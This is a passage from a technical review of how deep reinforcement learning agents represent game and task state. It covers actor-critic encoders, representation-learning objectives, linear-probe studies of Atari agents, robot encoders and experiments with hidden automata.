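Many agents, including the Pong player, combine the two approaches. One output, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts future reward. In the three-bit task, the actor needs only $x_1$. The critic predicts the value of the state under good play, which is 14.5 or 15.5, so it needs only $x_2$. If both outputs share an encoder, the encoder has to supply both bits, and the mean probe score rises to 83 percent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such sharing can cause interference, because if the critic's errors dominate training, the features may become good for predicting reward but poor for improving the policy.

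Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the effect of giving the actor and critic separate encoders. Their theoretical example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The smallest adequate features for the actor have two values, "accept" and "reject". The critic's smallest adequate features track how much reward is still to come, and an agent that saw only those could not tell a good part from a defective one.

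Garcin and colleagues then trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with many generated levels. When the actor and critic had separate encoders, the actor's held 96 percent less information about whether two moments were consecutive than a shared encoder did, while the critic's held more than four times as much as the shared one. The actors had largely discarded information about how the game unfolds, as the theory allows. But they kept some information they could have discarded, since their features contained 37 percent more information about future reward than the shared features did, even though nothing trained them to predict it. The researchers trace this to the critic, which influenced the policy's updates and so led the agent into situations where the screen revealed more about future reward.

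### Adding a second task

Suppose the agent also faces a second task, in which it earns a point for answering $x_3$, and an extra input indicates which task is on. An agent that kept only $x_1$ is still perfect at the first task but gets the second right only half the time, so it now needs $x_3$, which it could safely discard before. Walsh and colleagues apply the same principle in their method for reusing abstractions, which keeps a variable for future tasks if it is relevant to any task the agent has practised on.

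Probe scores depend on when the agent learns which task it faces. If the encoder runs before then, it has to pass on both $x_1$ and $x_3$, and the three probes score 100, 50 and 100 percent. This is why the repaired regulator theorem has the regulator summarise its data before it learns which game it is playing. But if the encoder also receives the task input, it can pass on only the bit the current task requires. Over an even mixture of tasks, this single feature matches $x_1$ and $x_3$ 75 percent of the time each. The mean probe score is again 67 percent, although the agent performs both tasks perfectly. An experimenter would have to probe each task separately to see that $x_3$ is fully present whenever the agent needs it.

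Neither task requires $x_2$, which changes the size of the reward but not the best answer. $x_2$ would matter if the agent could decline to answer the first task and receive a guaranteed 1.5 points instead. The agent should then answer when $x_2$ is 1 and decline when $x_2$ is 0.

### Objectives that keep too little

Researchers often train an encoder separately, before any reinforcement learning, on an objective that does not involve reward. An encoder like this might discard something the agent will need. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, analysed three such objectives. Each maximises a mutual information $I$, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With $Z_t$ for the features at time $t$ and $A_t$ for the action, they are:

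- forward information, $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$: current features and action should predict the next features;
- state-only information, $I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)$: current features should predict later ones, with the action left out;
- inverse information, $I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$: earlier and later features together should reveal the action.

Rakelly and colleagues proved that features that maximise forward information preserve the optimal values for every reward function. For each of the other two objectives, they built a small environment in which some features that maximise it merge states that need different actions. An agent using those features earned half of the best possible reward.

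They also tested the objectives on a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and then trained agents on the features. Inverse information did badly because the paddle's movements don't affect the fruit, so an encoder can identify the action without representing where the fruit is. Decoders recovered the fruit's position poorly, and the agents learned more slowly and finished with lower scores. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch anything. A single action sets the gripper, so its next position can't be predicted from its present one without knowing the action. Decoders given features trained on state-only information predicted the gripper's position about as well as chance, and agents using those features could at best move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.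 Forward information worked in both versions. In these experiments, agents played poorly when the state was poorly decodable because the missing variables were ones they needed.

The theorem about forward information assumes that reward depends on the state alone, so it does not cover the three-bit task, where reward also depends on the action. In that task, the only predictable part of the next state is $x_3$. An encoder could therefore reach the maximum of one bit of forward information by keeping $x_3$, which is useless for the task, while discarding $x_1$ and $x_2$, which matter. If the state included the points just earned, like a score on a screen, predicting the next state would require $x_1$ and $x_2$.

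Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested almost exactly this case. Small synthetic images contained a patch showing one random bit, redrawn at every step, and the agent earned a reward for matching it. This bit is the counterpart of $x_1$. Four objectives that predicted features or actions but not reward left the bit almost undecodable, with probe accuracies of 51 or 52 percent. Adding reward prediction raised this to 100 percent, and the resulting encoder still dropped bits that did not affect reward. Without reward, enlarging the encoder from 16 features to 1,024 raised accuracy only from 51 to 56 percent. Labelling just 2 percent of the steps with their reward raised it to 77 percent. Pendharkar chose the environments to show that the failure exists, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere.

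### Being allowed to forget

A trained agent does not necessarily discard everything it can. An agent could hold all three bits in its features and have a final layer that gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ a weight of zero. It would behave exactly like the agent that kept only $x_1$, but the probes would average 100 percent instead of 67. Optimality favours neither agent. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe ideal features as low-dimensional, because surplus information can slow learning, but informative enough to learn an optimal policy from. This is a design goal that an ordinary network may never reach. For example, Norton's expert Pong agents had frozen random encoders, which could not learn to discard anything.

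Whether a network discards information it no longer needs seems to depend on details of its training. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, measured this in networks trained on labelled examples, not by reinforcement. In one task, the network received the proportions of red and green in a checkerboard and the colours of a left and a right target, and had to pick the target that matched the board's main colour. The network needs the main colour to work out the direction, left or right, but not afterwards. In a small network trained from random weights, the last layer contained the full one bit of information about direction and approximately none about colour. When the researchers first trained the network to report the colour and then switched it to the usual task, some of the colour information remained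 permanently.

Kleinman and colleagues also trained an image classifier to report only whether a picture's category number was odd or even. Early in training, its last layer gained information about which of the ten categories the picture belonged to, then lost it around the hundredth pass through the data. The probes were small nonlinear networks, so the information had not merely become unreadable to a linear probe. The network lost the information when it was trained with small batches (128 examples or fewer) and a high learning rate. With a lower learning rate of 0.01, it kept the extra information and reached 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 96.5 and 96.8 percent for two networks that lost it. A difference of about one point in accuracy would give little indication of which network had kept the information.

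The definitions of Li and colleagues cover every state, but a reinforcement learning agent trains only on the states its own behaviour leads it to. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) illustrates this with a corridor that has a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent starts near the key, and opening the door earns a point only if it has the key. Once the agent has learned to fetch the key first, it always has the key when it reaches the door. It can then use its location as a shortcut and ignore whether it has the key, without losing any points. If the experimenter starts it beside the door without the key, it tries the door anyway.

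Suau found that a standard detail of training affects whether agents fall into this habit. The simplest updates reinforce an action in proportion to its value $Q(s,a)$. Moving towards the door with the key has a value of 1, so it gets strong reinforcement every time. Doing so without the key has a value of 0 and produces no update, so nothing discourages the mistake. The alternative is to use the advantage,

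$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the average value of being in that situation. Suppose that the agent's features contain only its location and that it moves at random. It has the key on 83 percent of its visits to the square by the door, and the average value there is 0.695. Moving towards the door then has an advantage of 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it, so the rarer mistake produces the larger update. For an agent that takes the best action 90 percent of the time, the figures are 0.006 and −0.994. The usual success barely changes the policy any more, while the rare failure changes it a lot.

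In three small grid worlds, agents trained on raw values did well from their usual starting points and badly when Suau forced them off their usual paths. Agents trained on advantages did well in both cases, and their choices depended more on whether they had the key. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, as most implementations of PPO do, removed the benefit. Larger batches helped the agents trained on raw values in two of the three worlds. Suau based the argument on these simple worlds and drew no conclusions about more complex ones. Still, subtracting $V(s)$ from the raw values changed which variables the agents relied on, even though it affects only the updates computed from limited samples and not the average update or the optimal policy.

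## Probing Atari agents for the game state

The three-bit example showed that a perfect player's features may reveal little about its game. The main evidence that trained agents are like this comes from one table in an appendix to a 2019 paper by Anand and colleagues. Most of the paper is about a method for training encoders without rewards or labels. Probing reinforcement learning agents was a side experiment, and Anand and colleagues warned that the results "require thorough investigation over different policies and models".

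### Labels from the console's memory

A probe needs true values to learn from. The Atari 2600 has 1,024 bits of memory to hold a game's complete internal state (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012), though a few cartridges added more. Anand and colleagues went through annotated copies of the program code for 22 games to find out which byte holds which fact. They identified about 300 variables, from five in Q*bert to 41 in Asteroids. Pong has six: the height of each paddle, the two coordinates of the ball and the two scores.

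*OCAtari* (2023), which presents a competing set of labels, points out two flaws in these labels. Games often draw an object at an offset from the position stored in memory, and for some games the labels leave out facts a player would need. A constant offset doesn't affect a probe that treats every value as a separate category, since it only renames the categories. Missing facts matter more, because if an agent relies on something that has no label, the test will underrate its features.

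For each game, Anand and colleagues trained an agent with PPO, the actor-critic algorithm behind the perfect Pong player. They recorded the agent playing, with a random action on about one step in five to vary the frames. Then they froze its encoder and trained a linear probe for each variable, leaving out variables that hardly changed. Pong's opponent's score, for example, would have been left out if the opponent almost never scored. Each game's result is an average over categories of variable: the player's character, small objects such as balls, other objects, displays such as scores and clocks, and everything else. Breakout has 31 variables in the last category, many of them recording whether a particular block is still there, and together they have no more weight in the average than the paddle.

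### Scores in 22 games

The table gives F1 scores for five of the games and the average over all 22. ST-DIM is the encoder Anand and colleagues proposed. The last column is for an encoder trained together with its probes on the true values. All scores come from frames of the PPO agent's play.

| Game | Agent's average result | Majority guess | Agent's features | Untrained network | ST-DIM | Trained on true values |
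|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Mean of 22 games | – | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

On average, the agents' features closed about a quarter of the gap between the majority guess and the encoder trained on true values, compared with 40 percent for the untrained network and about three quarters for ST-DIM. The agents' features did worse than the untrained network's in 20 of the 22 games and tied in Asteroids.

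The exception is Tennis, where the agent usually lost. Its features scored 0.66, higher than those of any other encoder, including the one trained on the true values. That encoder's score is therefore a reference point, not an upper limit. Anand and colleagues do not explain this result.

Some of the agents had learned nothing useful, which could account for the low average. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which points are hard to find, the agent never scored, and a probe on its features did slightly worse than always guessing the most common value. When an agent never receives a reward, its critic can predict future reward correctly by outputting zero for every screen, and training may have made the features differ less between screens as a result.

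The gap remains when the games where the agent failed are excluded. In the 17 games where the agent's average result was positive, its features scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.35 for the untrained network's. The agent's features were worse in 16 of those games and tied in one. In the other five games, the gap was wider, with averages of 0.27 for the agent and 0.47 for the untrained network.

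A positive result can still be a poor one, however. The clearest cases are games with a known maximum score. In Boxing, where 100 points is a knockout, the agent averaged 93.3 points, but its features scored 0.12, compared with 0.30 for the untrained network's. Pong is weaker evidence because the perfect player's features scored only 0.01 below the untrained network's, a difference too small to mean much with one agent. The striking result in Pong is that both scored far below ST-DIM.

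### One picture at a time

Atari agents normally receive the last four frames together, but those in the probe study seem to have received only one. Anand and colleagues list "none" under frame stacking in their settings, and they describe the PPO agent as the same encoder they used elsewhere plus two linear layers. The sample encoder in their published code also takes a single image. They do not specify the agent's input separately, so the single frame is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

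Each picture contained some information about motion because the preprocessing combined two successive frames, keeping the larger value of each pixel. A moving object could therefore appear twice. A double image of the ball shows the line it is travelling along, but not which way it is going.

If this is right, the Pong agent had no memory either, so it could not tell apart two histories that ended in the same picture. Its perfect record would then mean that Pong didn't require it to. Something else on the screen, possibly the opponent's paddle, may have made up for the missing information. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a winning Pong agent that could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden.

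The use of single frames does not explain the low probe scores, because all six labelled Pong variables are visible in one frame. The ball's direction, which one frame does not show, is not among them.

### What the averages leave open

Anand and colleagues published one number per game for the agents' features, with no breakdown by variable. Scores for individual variables could therefore differ widely in some games but only slightly in others.

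The published average of 0.23 for Breakout is consistent with two very different results. The game's variables fall into four categories, so the category scores add up to about 0.92. A probe might recover the ball's position almost perfectly from the agent's features and nothing else, or it might recover everything badly. Theory predicts the first result for an agent that keeps only the information it needs, so the second would be much more surprising.

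In Pong, the four category scores average 0.09, so they add up to at most 0.38 after allowing for rounding. The ball's coordinates could not have scored higher than that, even if the features held nothing about the paddles or the score. Boxing has three categories: the player's position, the opponent's position, and the displays (the clock and two scores). The agent can ignore the displays, but even if its features held nothing about them, the two position categories would average no more than 0.19. The encoder trained on true values must have reached at least 0.80 on the same positions. Facts the agent did not need therefore cannot explain its low score in Boxing, unless it could play without knowing the boxers' exact positions.

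### Exact values, rough positions and differences

An agent could probably play well even if a probe scores poorly at decoding the game state, because playing rarely requires as much precision as the probe's test does. The probe has to name the exact value of a byte, and an answer that is off by one counts as wrong, just like an answer that is off by a hundred.

Suppose the ball can be at 162 heights, all equally common, and an agent's features show only which of 18 nine-pixel bands it is in. A paddle more than nine pixels tall, centred on the right band, would meet the ball every time. But the probe has to give the same answer for all nine heights in a band, so it is right one time in nine. Its F1 score, averaged over all heights, is even lower, at 0.02. For the one height it predicts in each band, it identifies every frame but only a ninth of its predictions are correct, which gives an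 F1 of 0.2. For the other eight heights, the F1 is 0. If the researchers had instead measured how much of the variance in the ball's height the features explain, they would have found 99.7 percent.

An agent may also store differences between coordinates. In Pong, the next move depends on whether the ball is above or below the paddle, and by how much. If the two heights vary independently over 100 values each and the features contain only their difference, the best possible probe would predict the ball's exact height correctly 2 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing. A linear regression would explain half of the variance in the ball's height, and a probe for the difference itself would be right every time. Anand and colleagues had no label for differences, so their Boxing agent's features could in principle have encoded the exact distance to its opponent while probes for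 all four coordinates scored close to zero.

These examples show how a competent agent could get a low probe score, but there is no evidence that the Atari agents' features were like this. A simple test would be to repeat the probes with wider bands, or with differences between objects as the labels.

One explanation that does not work is that a linear classifier with 256 separate outputs can't read a position stored as a single number. Let $z$ be a feature equal to the ball's height. Give the output for each value $v$ the weight $v$ and the constant $-v^2/2$. Then

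$$\text{score}(v) = vz - \frac{v^2}{2} = \frac{z^2}{2} - \frac{(z-v)^2}{2},$$

which is highest for the value closest to $z$. So a linear probe could have found an exact height if one feature, or a weighted sum of features, had held it. It would have had to learn these weights from data, though. Each probe had 65,792 adjustable numbers (256 features times 256 values, plus 256 constants) and 35,000 training frames, and an imperfectly trained probe can miss something that is there.

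### The layer before the output

Anand and colleagues probed only the 256 features that each agent's network uses directly to choose actions and estimate future reward. Information about objects might be easier to find in earlier layers. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent trained with a different algorithm on Seaquest, a submarine game, had a unit that responded to submarines. The unit was in the third convolutional layer, before the network had combined the different parts of the image.

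Late layers in PPO agents may mostly encode what to do next. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks on a maze in which the agent had to make six left-or-right choices to reach a goal. One learned with PPO and the other with DQN, which estimates the value of every action and takes the best one. The networks had the same design apart from their output layers, and both solved the maze.

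Halvagal and colleagues then measured which states had similar features. In the PPO network, states had similar features if they had the same best action, whereas in the DQN network they did if they played the same role in the maze, for example because one was a mirror image of the other. These groupings are different, since 30 percent of all pairs of states had the same best action but only 2.4 percent played the same role. A third algorithm learned from its own current play, like PPO, but estimated values, like DQN, and its features were organised like DQN's. This suggests that the difference came from the learning objective rather than from how the agents gathered experience.

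The pattern in Pong was similar but weaker. PPO's grouping by action was strongest in the layers used only by the actor. The agents in the probe study had no such layers, since their actor was a single linear layer on top of the shared features, so any grouping by action had to happen in the features that Anand and colleagues probed. A DQN agent might therefore have given different results on the same test, though this is uncertain because a probe can still separate states whose features are similar but not identical.

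A few numbers may be enough for expert Pong. The agents that Norton trained on frozen random encoders had 64 units in the first trained layer. By the end of training, most of those units were dead, meaning that they output zero on all or nearly all screens. One agent finished with an average score of +18.8 and three live units, so its later layers received information about the screen only through those three numbers, except on the rare screens where other units were active. Norton did not test whether the Pong agents depended on their live units. But if three numbers can support play at this level, most of the facts in the console's memory may well be hard to recover from them.

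### Why random weights score well

An untrained encoder can do well because random weights turn different arrangements of pixels into different patterns of features. The probe, rather than the encoder, can then learn how these patterns relate to positions from 35,000 labelled frames. Anand and colleagues add that the architecture of convolutional networks may suit images even before training.

Probing the untrained network works better for some variables than for others. On the frames from PPO play, it scored 0.44 for game scores, clocks and other displays, against 0.05 for the majority guess. For small objects such as balls and missiles, it scored 0.13 against 0.10. A ball covers only a few pixels and hardly affects the features. The untrained network's lead over the agents may therefore come largely from large objects and displays. An agent could track the ball better than random weights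 do and still have a lower average score because it ignores the clock. Without scores for each variable, we can't tell how often this happened.

An encoder's score also depends on the frames used for probing. The same kind of untrained network scored 0.51 in Breakout on frames from random play but 0.34 on frames from the PPO agent's play. In Pong, the figures were 0.17 and 0.10. A skilled player reaches situations that random play doesn't, with longer rallies and fewer blocks left. Anand and colleagues compared the agents with the other encoders on the same frames, so the choice of frames doesn't bias the comparison in any obvious way.

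The Pong baseline may be too low for another reason. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes. Norton measured how far the average feature vector lies from zero compared with how much the vectors vary:

$$\text{offset} = \frac{\lVert \text{mean feature vector} \rVert}{\sqrt{\text{total variance of the features}}}.$$

For random encoders on Pong screens, the median was 27.5, meaning that the features were almost entirely constant and the differences between screens were tiny by comparison. Subtracting the average screen raised the number of live units in the next layer from 3–6 to 59–63. A linear probe has no units that can die, but it is trained in small steps, and a large constant part can slow its training. Norton also found that a trained encoder's offset falls early in training. If the offset affected the probes, it probably affected the untrained network more,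 and that network's true lead over the Pong player would be larger than 0.01. This remains a guess because Norton's encoders differed from those of Anand and colleagues.

### An encoder trained for something like the test

ST-DIM's high scores show that much more information was available on the screen than the probes could find in the agents' features. But ST-DIM's training was close to what the probes measure. The encoder processes a frame and then has to pick out the frame that really came next from a batch of 64 candidates. It makes the comparison patch by patch, with patches about one sixteenth the size of the screen, so it can't rely on one conspicuous object and ignore the others. To compare the features $\phi$ of two frames, it computes

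$$f(x_t, x_{t+1}) = \phi(x_t)^\top W\,\phi(x_{t+1}),$$

where $W$ is a table of learned weights. For any given candidate, this is just a weighted sum of the current frame's features. Anand and colleagues chose it because it pushes the encoder towards features from which the next frame's features are linearly predictable.

The objective therefore favours features that track everything that changes and that a linear probe can read. Training an agent to earn points encourages neither property, except where it helps the agent choose an action or predict reward. In Boxing, ST-DIM encoded the clock better than any other variable, with a score of 0.92 on frames from random play. Its scores for the positions of the two boxers, which matter far more for playing the game, were between 0.37 and 0.56.

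A useful way to describe the difference is to ask how much information a particular kind of probe can use. Xu and colleagues gave a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020). For a family $\mathcal V$ of probes, features $Z$ and a variable $Y$, it is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z).$$

The first term is the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that a probe in the family can achieve without the features as input, and the second is the lowest with them. In the earlier example of two features that are each +1 or −1, where the variable is whether they agree, the usable information is zero bits for linear probes and one bit for probes that can multiply the two features.

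An encoder can make the information about the ball in the picture easier to use, but it can't add to it. A linear probe could extract a lot of this information from ST-DIM's features, while reward training seems to have produced features from which the same probe could extract less than from random ones. Nonlinear probes would be needed to tell whether the information was gone or only harder to use, and Anand and colleagues did not report any for the agents.

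### Checks in both directions

Researchers who use probes have worried more about scores that are too high, because a flexible probe can learn a task with little help from the features. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which is about language models. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a second probe to predict these labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the first probe's score on the real task minus the second probe's score on the random one.

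In the Atari study, this kind of check would be most useful for the untrained network, because its score of 0.68 in Montezuma's Revenge might be largely due to what the probe itself learned. An experimenter could assign random labels to combinations of object positions and measure how well a probe learned them from the same features. If it did almost as well as on the real labels, the 0.68 would be weak evidence of how the encoder organises the game.

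A low score calls for the opposite check, which is to probe for something known to be in the features. The agent's preferred action is a natural choice, since it has to be linearly readable from the 256 features. A probe should recover it nearly every time, and if it didn't, the fault would lie in how the probe was trained. Anand and colleagues reported no such test, though it would have been easy to run and would have made the Pong result much more convincing.

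### Information that agents do not use

A high probe score would not have shown that the agents used the information either, because agents can ignore information that is easy to read. The clearest Atari example is in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016), which describes agents that learned Breakout, Seaquest and Bowling with the console's memory as their input. They did about as well as an earlier agent that had the screen as its input. In Seaquest, the player has to bring the submarine to the surface before the oxygen runs out. The oxygen level was in the agents' input, where a probe could have read it without error, but the agents did not use it or the counter for the number of divers they had picked up.

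Norton tested whether trained agents use particular units by setting some units' outputs to zero and letting the agent play again. If the live units are the ones that matter, zeroing them should ruin the agent's score, and zeroing the dead ones should make no difference. The results matched this prediction in the first Breakout experiments and, by a small margin, in Space Invaders, but not in three other experiments. Even activity is therefore an unreliable sign that the agent depends on a unit.

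The same approach would work for a state variable. If a probe can read the ball's height from a combination of features, the experimenter can change that combination to encode a different height and see whether the paddle moves to the wrong place. The agents in the probe study were not tested this way. A successful test on the Pong player would have shown that the features contained the ball's height and that the player relied on it, however low the average F1 score was.

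### The search for a replication

Anand and colleagues asked for more work on other policies and models, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of their agent probe with another algorithm, another network or several agents per game. Ramaswamy, Huang and colleagues published a reproduction of the paper, but it covers the comparison between ST-DIM and other encoders, and its code includes no probe of a trained agent. The claim that Atari agents represent the state worse than random networks is therefore based on a single set of agents from 2019.

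The closest thing to a second case is in Pokémon Red, a role-playing game. *From Offline Trajectories to Online Adaptation* trained an encoder on recorded play, using both the screen image and the console's memory. Some agents then learned with PPO while the encoder stayed frozen, and in others PPO also updated the encoder. Updating it made the features less decodable. A probe for the player's progress through the game had 3.7 times as much squared error as before, and probes for the map and the team's health got between 5 and 68 percent worse.

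As in the Atari study, training on reward made the state harder to decode, but here performance also suffered. On 48 starting positions that the agents had never seen, those with the frozen encoder collected two to eight times as much reward as the alternatives, including the agent whose encoder had changed. Features that are good enough for the situations an agent trains on may lack something it needs elsewhere. The Atari study could not have revealed this kind of loss, because it tested each agent on the game it had learned.

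### Robot encoders that capture more of the state

Recent work on robots seems at first to contradict the Atari result. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) compared nine existing image encoders, trained for purposes such as recognising photographs. They tested how well simple probes could recover the state of a simulated scene from each encoder's features. The state included the position, orientation, shape and material of every object, the lighting, and the robot's joint angles. Separately, they trained policies on top of each frozen encoder to imitate 50 demonstrations per task, and counted how often the policies succeeded.

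Encoders with higher state scores generally supported better policies. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across four sets of simulated tasks and averaged 0.75. The next best predictor, training and testing policies on only five demonstrations per task, averaged 0.35. With only nine encoders, each correlation is very uncertain (by the usual formula, a correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.93). But all four correlations were positive, and a smaller comparison with a real robot arm also favored encoders with higher state scores.

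Dong and colleagues also trained five of the encoders further, together with a policy, and added state prediction as a second objective. Success rates rose in all five cases, by 3 to 7 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the objective and saw performance change. It still doesn't show that the policy used the state variables, since an extra objective can improve training in other ways.

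Anand and colleagues examined encoders that had been trained by reward on one game, whereas Dong and colleagues asked which ready-made encoder gives a policy the best start. In Dong and colleagues' main experiments the encoder was frozen, so the policy could not recover anything the encoder had failed to capture. A single policy also had to learn up to 50 tasks, with a text instruction specifying which one to do, and an encoder that must serve 50 tasks can discard much less information than an encoder for Pong.

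Some results in the robot study support the idea that only the relevant part of the state matters. In the set of 50 tasks, the score for object shape alone ranked the encoders slightly more accurately than the score for the full state. In one of the other sets, the score for object orientation was more accurate than the full-state score by a wider margin. The full-state score was the best choice for someone who did not know in advance which variables the tasks would need.

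However, a higher state score is not always an advantage. In *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, Kosova and Croce (2026) trained two video encoders of identical design on the same recordings of a simulated walking robot. One learned to reproduce the video, and the other learned to predict the features of hidden parts of the video from the visible parts. Linear probes explained 78 percent of the variance in the robot's physical state from the first encoder's features and 47 percent from the second's. Probes for the robot's action, a kind missing from the Atari study, scored 44 and 23 percent. A separate agent had chosen the actions in the recordings, so neither encoder's training required it to represent them.

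Kosova and Croce then trained a model on each set of features to predict how the features would change after an action. Over a single step, the two models were about equally accurate. When each model continued from its own predictions for 47 steps, its errors were on average 8.0 times as large for the first encoder, and 6.5 times for the second, as when it received the true features at every step. The errors thus grew by a smaller factor for the second encoder, whose features revealed less about the robot's state, perhaps because those features were also less sensitive to visual noise. Kosova and Croce did not train a policy on either encoder, so it is unknown which would have made the robot walk better.

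## Experiments in which the hidden state is known exactly

The Atari study left unclear which of the labelled variables the agents needed and how close their play was to the best possible. Both questions can be answered exactly in a small enough task. For *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) built tasks in which the experimenter knows the hidden state at every step and can compute the best achievable score.

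### Steering a hidden automaton

Each task has a hidden finite automaton, a machine with a few states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. Symbols appear one at a time, and each one moves the automaton to its next state. The agent chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and the environment picks one at random on the rest. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how many steps are left, but never the state. It earns one point if the automaton finishes in an accepting state and nothing otherwise.

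In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent wins if the final number is even. If there have been five 1s and the agent controls the last step, it should choose 1. If the environment controls the last step, the agent wins half the time, whatever happened earlier. The best possible agent therefore wins 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent of episodes. Random play wins 50 percent, or 0.67 of the optimum.

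For other automata, a computer can find the optimum by working backwards from the last step:

$$V(q,r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1) + (1-c)\,\underset{a}{\operatorname{mean}}\,V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1).$$

Here $V(q,r)$ is the best chance of winning from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, $c$ is the chance that the agent controls a step, and $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$. With no steps left, $V$ is 1 in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Allchin reports each agent's success rate as a fraction of this optimum.

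Nayebi's argument applies almost directly to parity, since two histories can end in the same few symbols and still require opposite final choices. If the agent's final choice is right with probability $p$, it wins $0.5p + 0.25$ of its episodes, so it needs a $p$ of about 0.78 to reach 85 percent of the optimum. Shortcuts hardly help. For example, an agent could remember only the latest random symbol and cancel its effect by repeating it at the next opportunity, but this fails when two random symbols come in a row. The chance of that never happening in a 16-step episode is 4 percent.

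### Better training improved play and state tracking together

Allchin's agents used a GRU, a recurrent network that updates a memory vector after each symbol. When Allchin trained such a network directly on the true states, it identified them without error, even in episodes four times as long as those in training. The network was therefore capable of tracking the state, even in agents that did not learn to do so.

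Agents trained with A2C, a simpler actor-critic algorithm than PPO, learned almost nothing. On parity they reached 0.66 of the optimum, no better than random play, and a linear probe for the state was only one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common state. With PPO, the reward rose to 0.79 and the probe's margin to 13 points. In another task, the symbols form a binary number and the state is its remainder after division by three. Switching from A2C to PPO on this task raised the reward from 0.51 to 0.96 and the probe's margin from 2 points to 34. With five times as much training, the A2C agents matched PPO on the remainder task but still played no better than chance on parity.

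Allchin then varied the divisor, which changes the number of states. The table compares ordinary PPO agents with agents that also learned to predict the true state from labels. The last column is the probe's lead over the majority guess for the ordinary agents, divided by its lead for the agents trained with labels.

| States | Reward, ordinary agents | Reward, agents also trained on the state | Probe's relative lead |
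|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

The rewards are estimates from a limited number of episodes, so they can slightly exceed 1. The first row does not test memory, because the remainder after division by two is the last symbol and an agent that always chooses 0 plays perfectly. As the number of states rose from three to eleven, the ordinary agents' reward and the probe's lead both fell, though unevenly. Teaching agents the state restored most of the lost reward. This suggests that the state mattered, although the extra objective may also have helped in other ways, as it may have in Dong and colleagues' robot study.

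Making the state easier to observe had a similar effect. In the five-state task, Allchin added a second symbol to each observation, which identified the true state one time in ten and was otherwise noise. The reward rose from 0.50 to 0.90, and the probe's lead grew from 17 to 38 points.

### 153 new automata

Parity and the last-symbol automaton both have two states, but an agent can safely forget earlier symbols only in the last-symbol automaton, where the symbol 0 leads to the same state from anywhere. In parity, 0 leaves the state unchanged and 1 switches it, so two histories that lead to different states stay in different states as long as the same symbols follow both. Parity and the remainder tasks with an odd divisor are permutation automata, meaning that no symbol merges two states.

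Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states, 103 of them permutation automata, and trained five PPO agents on each. For each agent, Allchin measured how much of the possible improvement over the majority guess the probe achieved:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{majority accuracy}}{1 - \text{majority accuracy}}.$$

If the majority guess is right 40 percent of the time and the probe is right 70 percent of the time, recovery is 0.5. An automaton failed the state probe if the average recovery for its five agents was below 0.5.

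| Outcome | Permutation automata | Other automata | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| State not recovered | 86 | 20 | 106 |
| State recovered, reward below 0.85 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| State recovered, reward 0.85 or more | 9 | 17 | 26 |

In the 106 cases where the probe failed to recover the state, the median reward was 0.48 of the optimum, and only two of them reached 0.85. Agents scored at least 0.85 on 28 automata in all, and the probe recovered the state on 26 of those. On tasks that needed the hidden state, agents rarely succeeded when the probe could not recover it. One would expect the opposite from the Atari result alone. The difference in tasks could explain this, because Allchin chose automata that random play could not solve, while the Atari probes also covered facts that a player could ignore.

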